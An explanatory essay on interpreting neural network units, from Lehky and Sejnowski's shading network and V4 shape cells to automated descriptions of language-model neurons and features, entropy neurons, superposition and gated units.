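The smoke-and-rain unit has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. When there is smoke but no rain, the input is (1,0), and the unit's sum, its activation and the slope of the ReLU are all 1. Suppose the windows should have opened wider, so that δ = −0.4 for the unit that opens them. If the outgoing weight is +1.5, the gradient for the first incoming weight is 1 × 1 × 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6. With a step size of 0.1, that weight rises from 2 to 2.06. The bias, which behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1, rises from −1 to −0.94. The weight for rain does not change, because its input was 0. The unit now outputs 1.12 on the same input.

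If the outgoing weight is −1.5 instead, the gradient is +0.6, so the first weight falls to 1.94, the bias falls to −1.06, and the unit outputs 0.88. The two versions had identical incoming weights, inputs and activations before this step, but now this one is less sensitive to smoke and the other is more sensitive. Both changes raise the sum at the window-opening unit by 0.18.

Over many training steps, such differences can produce very different tuning. For example, an image might have only two brightness values, one for the top half and one for the bottom. When light comes from above, a bump is bright at the top (1,0) and a hollow is bright at the bottom (0,1). Two ReLU units both start with incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and no bias, so each outputs 0.5 for either image. Each connects to its own output unit with a fixed weight of 1. The first output unit's target is 0.9 for a bump and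 0.1 for a hollow. The second output unit's target is 0.9 for both, because it signals that a curved surface is present.

For the first unit, δ is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 on the bump and 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 on the hollow. A step size of 0.1 moves its incoming weights to 0.54 and 0.46. For the second unit, δ is −0.4 on both images, so both weights move to 0.54. If training continues, the first unit's weights approach 0.9 and 0.1, and the second's approach 0.9 and 0.9. Both units start with the same incoming weights and receive the same images, but only the first becomes a detector of light from the top.

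In a real network the outgoing weights change as well. Their gradient is ∂E/∂vₖ = a·δₖ, where a is the unit's own activation. So if a hidden unit initially responds slightly more to bumps, training tends to strengthen its connection to the convex outputs, and this connection sharpens its preference for bumps. Lehky and Sejnowski therefore needed random starting weights, because if all the hidden units had started with identical weights, they would have received identical changes and could not have specialised.

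This is a reason not to read the projective-field argument too strongly. If targets shape tuning, a trained unit's tuning is some evidence about its targets, unlike in a network wired at random. The evidence is limited because the images also shape the tuning, through the factor xᵢ. Elongated receptive fields can even appear without any targets. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* models units that adapt to natural images by a local rule, with no desired output, while inhibiting one another so that they don't all learn the same thing. The resulting variety of receptive fields depends mainly on the statistics of the images. An elongated field is therefore roughly what one would expect of many units in a vision network, whatever their job.

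Brains may not learn this way. Backpropagation sends each error back through a weight that exactly matches the outgoing one, which neuroscientists generally consider impossible in the brain. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that learning can succeed without this match. In their method, a fixed random number rₖ replaces each vₖ in the formula, so a unit's outgoing weights no longer directly shape its tuning.

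The two still come to match, at least in shallow networks, because the outgoing weights gradually align with the random ones, as *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* describes. For example, suppose a tanh unit starts with all its weights at zero, the input is 1, δ = −0.4 and r = −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the incoming weight becomes −0.06, and the activation is almost the same. If the error persists, the outgoing weight then changes by −0.1 × (−0.06) × (−0.4) = −0.0024, which is negative like r. An error of +0.4 would produce the same change, because the activation and the error would both switch sign and the two switches would cancel. Tuning and outgoing weights come to match under both rules, but under this one the outgoing weights do the adapting. The method works less well as networks get deeper.

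### Better inputs recover part of the job

Lehky and Sejnowski's own data provide the best objection to the claim that only outgoing connections reveal a unit's function. The hidden units' responses to bars had not shown the difference between the unit types, but their responses to shaded images showed part of it. The convexity units stood out because their activations across these images clustered around two values, as one would expect of units that signal one of two alternatives. Without examining any outgoing weights, a researcher could have sorted the images by cluster, compared the surfaces, and inferred that the units distinguish bumps from hollows.

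Research on V4, an area midway along the macaque cortex's object-processing pathway, has undergone a similar correction. For almost 50 years, researchers studied how its cells respond to shape in terms of flat patterns. In *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009) showed the animals eight three-dimensional shapes, each lit from four directions, along with flat controls. The cells were broadly selective for both shape and lighting direction, and had no single preferred direction of light.

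Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) searched more widely in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*. They started from random solid shapes, repeatedly made variants of the ones a cell responded to most, and showed some of the most effective shapes both as shaded solids and as flat shapes with the same outline. Of 143 cells, 94 responded more to the solid versions on average. One cell responded about twice as strongly to solids as to the matching flat shapes. Someone who tested that cell only with flat shapes could have described its preferred outline accurately but missed that depth mattered more.

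Tests with larger sets of images also show how much a label can depend on the choice of image. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes*, ran such tests on a neural network fitted to recordings from V4. The network predicts the responses of 3,048 small patches of cortex, each containing about 100 cells. Patches that preferred outline shapes to textures also tended to prefer solid surfaces to flat ones. But about a quarter of the patches switched their preference between solid and flat surfaces when the solids had realistic textures instead of plain shading. These are predictions from a model, and cells within a patch can differ, so the exact share may not hold for single cells.

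These researchers all improved the label of a V4 cell without needing to know where it sends its signals. Some labeling mistakes come from testing too few kinds of input, not from ignoring the projective field. But even a complete account of what drives a cell would not show what the cell is used for. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied a network trained only to classify images and found many units selective for the curvature of boundaries, some nearly as selective as exemplary V4 cells. Similar tuning can therefore serve object classification, but this doesn't show that V4 cells serve the same purpose.

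### Where the labels come from

Lehky and Sejnowski could interpret hidden units in the shading network from their outgoing weights because they already knew what the output units stood for. If they had swapped the rows for convex and concave surfaces before training, a hidden unit that excited the top row would have helped to signal a hollow instead of a bump, and its outgoing weights would not have shown the swap. A unit's projective field therefore reveals what the unit signals only if the function of its targets is known. In this network, the output units' labels were tied to surface shape, because the designers had computed the desired outputs from the actual curvature of each simulated surface. In the cortex, a cell's targets are other cells whose function is usually just as uncertain as its own.

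The choice of training images also contributed to the labels. A hollow lit from below could produce the same image as a bump lit from above, and the trained network's convexity units would then respond as they do to a bump. That response is an error if the units are supposed to signal convexity, as the designers intended, but not if they are supposed to signal "brighter towards the top", which would have served equally well throughout training. The outgoing weights are the same under both descriptions, so they do not determine which is correct.

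Each hidden unit in the shading network affects the output only directly, so its 24 outgoing weights describe its whole effect. In a language model with many layers, such as GPT-2, most units also affect the output through later units. Language models do have outputs that people can interpret, namely tokens, so researchers can describe a unit by the tokens it promotes as well as by the text that activates it. Dravid and colleagues did this when they measured how selectively units act on the vocabulary.

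These objections do not refute what Lehky and Sejnowski claimed about the brain, because their claim was modest. Their network shows that cells with elongated receptive fields could do something other than find boundaries. It does not show that such cells compute curvature, though they thought the idea more plausible because people can estimate the slant of a surface from its shading. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) recommended considering a cell's projective field in addition to its receptive field. They also noted that some hidden units had irregular fields, and that groups of units might carry information that no single unit reveals.

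Applying the recommendation to the cortex requires knowing a cell's targets and what they do, or at least stimulating the cell and watching what changes. Sejnowski's chapter "What Are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?" appeared in *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (van Hemmen and Sejnowski, 2006), a collection of questions the field had yet to answer. The input side has gaps too. According to *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* (Chen, Srinath and Connor, 2025), almost nothing is known about how the visual cortex computes its shape signals from the simpler signals that reach it.

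## Describing language-model neurons by what triggers them and by what they change

Researchers can describe a language model's units by the text that activates them and by the tokens they promote. Automated catalogues have mostly recorded only the activating text, and it is often hard to guess from this how a unit changes the model's predictions.

### The standard pipeline

A large model has hundreds of thousands of units, and a sparse autoencoder can extract more than a hundred thousand features from a single layer, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of the units in GPT-2. Most later work follows the same steps, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of them.

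Researchers run the model over a large body of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record each feature's activation at every token. For each feature, they then pick passages where it is active, traditionally those where it is most active, and show them to a second model, which writes a short description. According to the research group EleutherAI, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 a list of tokens with their activations, one per line. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. One feature was active in passages that contained "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama described it as words for movement or change in a direction, often a return.

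The last step is to score the description. Bills and colleagues introduced a method for this called simulation, in which a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example, if the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97.

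This calculation doesn't use the unit's outgoing weights. If someone reversed the sign of all of them, the unit would suppress every token it had promoted, but the description would still score 0.97.

Later scoring methods are cheaper but share this property. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should above all separate text that activates a feature from text that doesn't, since a typical autoencoder feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. In their detection test, a model uses the description to decide which passages activate the feature. In their fuzzing test, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features this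 way at $1,300, against about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Where triggers mislead

Even a description that covers only what activates a feature depends on which passages the second model saw. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on top-activating examples were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be useful. Researchers who use only the strongest examples both to produce descriptions and to score them won't notice the missed weaker activations.

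*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemantic features. It proposes testing the descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For example, the label "legal text" would easily pass a test that used recipes, but a contract that doesn't activate the feature would count against the label.

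Different datasets can also lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues that showed this in the language model BERT. A researcher who uses only one dataset can't see this inconsistency, because the examples from that dataset may look coherent.

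Sometimes a dataset contains no text that activates a given feature. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on a sample of web text and found that, on average, 15 per cent of the features in each layer's largest autoencoder never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, the figure was 1 per cent. Researchers often call features that never activate "dead", but most of the features that were inactive on the web text did activate on the Pile.

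For image models, researchers can avoid choosing a dataset by generating an image instead. They start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. The result is called a feature visualisation. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that one can deliberately alter a network so that its visualisations show an arbitrary pattern, unrelated to how the network handles natural images. They also found that networks that had not been altered process visualisations very differently from natural images, so a visualisation may be a poor guide to what a unit responds to in practice.

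All these errors concern the trigger, and better sampling could in principle correct them. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues found a different problem when they intervened on units that Bills and colleagues had described. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the units lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their descriptions. This result calls for some caution because other units may carry the same information, in which case changing one unit would make little difference. Even so, a high simulation score was not evidence that the model used the unit as its description suggested.

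### Reading a feature from its effect

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual descriptions of what triggers a feature with two kinds of description based on its effects. The simpler kind, vocabulary projection, uses the feature's outgoing weights, much as Lehky and Sejnowski used projective fields. Multiplying a feature's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. The feature most promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and most suppresses those with the lowest.

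Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers and the vocabulary only two tokens, "war" and "deal". The unembedding gives "war" a score of three times the first number and "deal" three times the second, and ignores the third. A unit with the output vector (2, −1, 0) then has a projection of 6 for "war" and −3 for "deal". This leaves out the normalisation that models apply just before the unembedding, which will matter later. In a real model the projection has tens of thousands of entries, and GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the top and bottom 50 entries.

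For the other method, TokenChange, the researchers ran 32 random passages through the model twice, once normally and once with the feature forced to a high value. They averaged the change in each token's score and gave GPT-4o mini the tokens that had changed most. Vocabulary projection follows only the direct path from the feature to the output, while TokenChange also measures effects that pass through later layers. That difference should matter most for features in early layers, and vocabulary projection did predict the effects of those features less well.

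One feature in their study activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so someone looking only at its triggers would label it a feature for business competition. But when it is active, it promotes words related to war. Its triggers and effects together suggest that it helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from either alone.

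*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the work, describes another example, a feature in Gemma-2 2B. The words that most activate it include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", while the tokens it promotes include "day", "week" and "year". The feature seems to supply the second word of phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

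Such mismatches are to be expected in a model that predicts the next token. A neuron responds to the text up to its position, and its output to the residual stream helps predict the text that follows. Words that often appear next to each other, such as "election" and "year", can have different meanings, so what triggers a neuron can differ in meaning from what it helps predict.

The effect methods also take much less computation, because they don't require a search through a large dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every feature in Gemma-2 2B's feed-forward layers with top-activating examples takes about 140 times as much computation as with vocabulary projection, and about 390 times as much as with TokenChange.

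### Two tests for a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods by testing descriptions of 12,160 features. Of these, 9,600 came from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and the other 2,560 were individual units in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

The first test checks whether a description matches what triggers a feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average was higher for the first five. It failed if the feature stayed at zero on all ten sentences, so a poor method can score far below 50 per cent.

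The second test concerns the feature's effects. The researchers gave the model three open-ended beginnings, such as "I think", and let it continue each one with the feature forced to four different values, producing 12 short texts. They made two more sets of texts by forcing two other randomly chosen features, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

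The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the trigger test, then the percentage that passed the steering test. For the last column, GPT-4o mini wrote a single description from the evidence of all three methods.

| Features | Top-activating examples | Vocabulary projection | TokenChange | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
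| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward layers | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, individual units | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Among the three single methods, top-activating examples did best on the trigger test in every row. The two effect methods, TokenChange and vocabulary projection, usually did best on the steering test. But for Llama's residual stream, top-activating examples matched TokenChange and clearly beat vocabulary projection, and for GPT-2's residual stream, all three methods were within about a point of one another. Combining the evidence usually helped on both tests. Joining the three finished descriptions end to end raised the steering results a little further in all four rows but lowered the trigger results.

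The last row is the most relevant to single units. Trigger descriptions passed the trigger test 86 per cent of the time but the steering test only 37 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Writing several trigger descriptions and keeping the best raised these figures to 90 and 39 per cent. Vocabulary projection did better on steering, at 46 per cent, and the combinations in this row did not improve on it. None of these methods reliably describes what forcing a single unit does to the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make the features in these layers harder to steer with.

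Triggers and effects are often related. The researchers compared trigger descriptions and vocabulary projections by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two matched in 41 per cent of cases. In 23 per cent they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as elections and years. In another 23 per cent the projection suggested a more general concept than the triggers did, and in 13 per cent there was no clear relation. Because the descriptions were selected this way, mismatches could well be more common among all features.

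The tokens a feature promotes can help researchers find what triggers it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public catalogue listed as dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. Some prompts were sentences, and others were random combinations of those tokens. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features but only 9 per cent of those from feed-forward layers. One feature listed as dead promoted words about games and players, and a line about "player agency" and branching stories activated it.

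### How far to trust the steering test

The steering results depend on forcing a feature to values it might never take on ordinary text. To make features comparable, the researchers chose two positive and two negative values that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed average amount. The autoencoder features in the study use variants of the ReLU and are never negative, so half the texts for these features came from values they cannot take on their own. In a check on 800 features, stronger forcing gave similar results but more garbled text.

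The test also held the feature at the forced value at every token, after openings with almost no context. A feature that normally activates on one word in a sentence about tariffs might do something different when it is active throughout a sentence that begins "I think". The war feature's usual effect may depend on what the rest of the network is doing when a text is about trade. A description could therefore fail the steering test and still be right about what the feature does on ordinary text.

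GPT-4o mini wrote most of the descriptions and also judged which texts matched them, so it could have favoured associations that people wouldn't naturally make. To check this, the researchers had three graduate students do the same matching task for 100 features. The model did better than the students and passed a statistical test of whether it could acceptably replace a human judge. In a separate check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features directly. They too preferred trigger descriptions for explaining what activates a feature and vocabulary projections for explaining its effects, though the advantage of projections was smaller than in the automated test. The overall pattern therefore doesn't seem to result from using GPT-4o mini as the judge, but differences of a few points in the table may not mean much. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *FADE* that the field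 has no standard way of testing descriptions.

Researchers can force a feature to a chosen value to see what it can do, or remove it while the model reads ordinary text to see what it contributes at its natural values. Removing a feature has no effect on text where it was already inactive, so researchers first need to find text that activates it, which can be hard if its trigger is obscure.

### Clear effects with obscure triggers

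Paulo and colleagues found a feature of this kind in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Activating it makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could not identify a simple pattern in the text that activates it. A description of its triggers scored only 0.6 for detection.

The feature does have a trigger, since it activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation. But judging from the text alone whether that is likely requires repeating much of the model's computation up to that point. In a more capable model, that computation could be even harder while the effect remained just as easy to name. Paulo and colleagues call features like this output features, and they see the simplicity of their effects as one reason to describe them that way rather than by their triggers.

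To find such features automatically, they needed a score that measures effects. A language model reads text that Gemma generated with the feature forced on, and the researchers record how probable it then finds the description. They subtract the same quantity for text generated normally:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the feature forced) − log p(description | normal text)]

If the description is "words about reputation" and forcing the feature fills the text with such words, S is positive, while if forcing it makes no visible difference, S is close to zero. A crude intervention could make any description score well by forcing the same words every time, so scores can be compared fairly only between interventions of equal strength. As controls, Paulo and colleagues used features from an untrained autoencoder and descriptions assigned at random, and both scored lower than the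 real features with their own descriptions.

Across features in that layer, the effect score and the fuzzing score had a slight negative correlation, so features whose triggers were harder to describe tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. Discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score would therefore remove some of the features whose effects are easiest to describe.

This matters for steering, in which people force a feature on to change a model's behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the top tokens of its vocabulary projection. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores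 were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. The tests covered single features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 models, and features from other parts of a network may behave differently.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined the common shortcut of choosing the features whose activations correlate best with the desired behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, the top-ranked features were not the best set to steer with.

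### Entropy neurons

Vocabulary projection assumes that a unit affects the output by favouring some tokens over others. Some units in the last layer of GPT-2 have large output vectors but hardly favour any token. Their projections are nearly flat, so an explainer model would find no theme in the top 50 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because forcing them to higher values had an unusually large effect on the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

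Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these units act. The units' large weights suggested that they had a function, because training penalises large weights and would have tended to shrink useless ones. The units act through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding.

In Llama models, the normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. If the stream in the three-number example is (5, 1, 1), the squares are 25, 1 and 1, their average is 9 and the divisor is 3. The unembedding multiplies the first two normalised numbers by three, so "war" gets a score of 5 and "deal" a score of 1. This gap of 4 gives "war" a probability of 98 per cent.

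Now suppose a unit adds (0, 0, 6). Its vocabulary projection is zero for both tokens, because the unembedding ignores the third number. But the stream becomes (5, 1, 7), which raises the divisor to 5. The scores fall to 3 and 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks to 2.4 and the probability of "war" drops to 92 per cent. The unit has made the model less confident without favouring either token.

Even this description depends on what else is in the stream. If the stream had started as (5, 1, −7), its divisor would have been 5. Adding (0, 0, 6) would give (5, 1, −1), lowering the divisor to 3 and raising the probability of "war" from 92 to 98 per cent. The unit would now increase the model's confidence, with the same activation and outgoing weights.

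GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average of the stream's entries, but the principle is the same. The model's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so it could use every direction in the stream, but Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions to which it gives almost no weight. The output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely along these directions.

The researchers confirmed the mechanism by ablation on ordinary text. They set a unit's activation to its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, first with normalisation working as usual and then with its divisor fixed at its original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen units, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar units in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma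 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

TokenChange would probably not identify such a unit either. Forcing the unit on would shrink all the scores towards zero, and the tokens that changed most would be those that had extreme scores in the sampled passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their effect methods can only describe features that people can express through tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues studied one entropy neuron in GPT-2, unit 2378 in the last layer, by giving the model sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model predicts the second copy with great confidence, and the unit becomes more active there. When the researchers capped the unit's activation at its average for the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the unit had been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition considerably reduced the unit's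 activation.

Lowering the model's confidence increases its error slightly when its prediction is right and reduces it much more when it is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes". The neuron was active there and reduced the error. Someone who saw only the neuron's top-activating examples or its projection would be unlikely to guess that it limits error by lowering the model's confidence.

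In a follow-up, *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also influence which answer a model gives. They used prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether it answered "Italy", "France" or something else. In Phi-1.5, they ablated 12 entropy neurons, less than 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer. This changed the model's type of answer more often than nearly all of 100 ablations of 12 random neurons did, and the changes were mostly towards copying the prompt.

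But the effect was small. Of the answers that had come from neither source, 2.5 per cent switched to the copied one, compared with 0.3 per cent after random ablations. Of those that had come from the model's own knowledge, 0.4 per cent switched, compared with 0.2 per cent. The evidence was also weaker for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Rescaling the scores in the three-number example cannot change which token comes first, so the switches in real models probably also involve something else, such as the units' small direct effects on particular tokens or the constants that some models add after rescaling. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively small output weights, so large weights are not a reliable way to identify them.

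Stolfo and colleagues also describe units whose projections show a clear pattern that suggests the wrong function. Raising the activation of unit 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions towards how often each token occurs in general, which is a sensible fallback when the model is unsure. But the unit's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which would seem to move predictions away from those frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model already tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the true frequencies means making common tokens less likely. The projection correctly shows which tokens the unit promotes and suppresses, but the result depends on what the rest of the network has already predicted.

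## How other units change what a unit signals

A layer can compute a result that none of its units represents. Suppose three ReLU units read the same number x, and a later unit adds up their activations with outgoing weights of 1, 2 and 2:

y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

When x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, y is the square of x, but no hidden unit outputs squares. One copies x, another outputs the amount by which x exceeds 1, and the third outputs the amount by which x exceeds 2. If the outgoing weights are changed to 1, −2 and 2, y is 1 when x is odd and 0 when x is even.

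| x | Hidden activations | Sum with weights 1, 2, 2 | Sum with weights 1, −2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 1 |

Someone who recorded only the hidden activations could not tell which network they came from. Searching them for patterns wouldn't help, because across these four inputs the activations vary most along the direction (1, 0.74, 0.33) in both networks, and neither network's outgoing weights point in that direction. The outgoing weights distinguish the networks only when considered together. One can't infer squaring from an outgoing weight of 2 on the middle unit without also knowing what the other two units compute and how much each contributes.

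### More features than units

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, are a common case in which a unit's activation is ambiguous without the activations of its neighbours. One explanation for them is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in 2022. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, each spanning several units.

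Suppose units A and B together represent three features. Snow in a picture produces the activations (1, 0), a dog produces (0, 1) and a car produces (0.6, 0.8). Fainter features produce proportionally smaller activations. If unit A outputs 0.6, the picture may contain a car or a light dusting of snow. Unit B's output distinguishes the two, because it is 0.8 for the car and 0 for the snow.

Later units can use the difference. A ReLU unit that takes A and B as inputs, with weights of 1 and −0.75, outputs 0.6 for the light snow. Its weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for the car and negative for the dog, so it outputs 0 for both. It detects snow correctly, although neither A nor B is a snow unit.

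The arrangement fails when too many features are present at once. Light snow (0.6, 0) and a slightly indistinct dog (0, 0.8) together give (0.6, 0.8), the same activations as a car. Superposition therefore works best when most features are absent from most inputs. Most autoencoder features are rare, which suggests that language meets this condition.

### Removing a unit when others can replace it

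Other units also affect what an ablation shows. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six units involved in the pattern "an" followed by a vowel. The experimenters switched off nearly all the other units in the same layers, then tested all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, which is zero when the two are identical.

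The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six units and 0.06 with all of them. Keeping only unit 11888 in layer 14 lowered it to 0.68, so that unit alone can produce most of the reduction. But removing it from the full group hardly changed the predictions, because several other units could make up for it. A researcher who only ablated unit 11888 would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

Some units have fewer substitutes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a unit that helps a model name state capitals. In most of the examples tested, steering this unit alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. So a single unit can sometimes be the right thing to study, but a weak effect from ablating one may only mean that other units can compensate for its loss.

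### Gated units

In the gated units of most recent language models, a single unit already combines two signals that other units have written to the residual stream. Its activation, as before, is the product of Swish(w_gate·x) and w_in·x, where

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero. Swish(2) is 1.76, Swish(−1) is −0.27 and Swish(−8) is −0.003.

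Gerstner and Schütze classified the units of 12 such models by comparing each unit's two input weight vectors and its output weight vector. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They counted a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a clear relation. For the gate vector, only the strength of the relation matters, not its sign, because gated units allow signs to be reversed.

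| Type | Linear input and output vectors | Gate and output vectors | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Related | Adds more of what the unit detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Removes some of what the unit detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Unrelated | Strengthens a direction if the gate's condition holds |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens a direction if the gate's condition holds |
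| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Raises or lowers the gate's direction, depending on the linear input |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes something different from either input |

In one illustration, a conditional enrichment unit has linear input and output vectors that both stand for the word "review", and a gate vector that detects whether the next word should be a verb. Suppose the stream already favours "review", so that w_in·x = 2. If a verb is likely and the gate's sum is also 2, the gate outputs 1.76, the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.5, and the unit strengthens "review". With mild evidence against a verb and a sum of −1, the gate outputs −0.27, the activation is −0.27 × 2 = −0.54, and the unit weakens "review". With strong evidence against a verb and a sum of −8, the unit does almost nothing.

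The reversal in the middle case would not occur with a ReLU gate, because the gate would output zero. Researchers have often treated Swish like ReLU, so they would have overlooked this reversal.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze present as representative, about 25 per cent of all units write along a direction that they also read. The share reaches 50 per cent in layers 7 to 11 of the model's 28. More than 80 per cent of these units are conditional enrichment units. The few in late layers tend to be proportional change or depletion units. All 12 models followed the same broad pattern, with mostly enrichment in the early-middle layers and a shift towards depletion at the end, although the first layer varied a good deal between models.

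The remaining three quarters of the units in Llama-3.2-3B count as orthogonal output, but this depends on the threshold of 0.5. Many belong to clusters that tend towards enrichment or depletion without reaching it. The vectors of enrichment units also don't match perfectly, so a unit might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin", adding something related instead of repeating what was there.

### What the weights predict and what the unit does

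A unit's type describes its weights, but the unit can behave differently on actual text. Gerstner and Schütze examined a depletion unit in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose vectors concern the word "again". Based on its weights, it should push "again" down when the stream contains evidence both for and against it. Many of its strong positive activations fit this, since they fall on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". But on the word "once", where "again" would be a plausible continuation, the gate is slightly negative and the linear input is positive, so the activation is negative and the unit reinforces "again".

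Gerstner and Schütze also find that a unit can detect a single concept even when its two reading vectors are at right angles. For example, a gate vector of (1, 0) and a linear input vector of (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with a concept in the direction (1, 1). If both vectors were (1, 0), the unit would activate positively on any input whose first number was positive. With the two different vectors, a strong positive activation requires both numbers to be positive, which excludes many false alarms. They call this double checking. One unit in OLMo-7B double checks for the word "well", and its highest activation in their sample came on "Oh" in a text that continued "Oh, well".

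These interpretations cover a handful of units, all from the last few layers and chosen because they looked interpretable. No ablation experiments had yet tested the suggested functions of the types.

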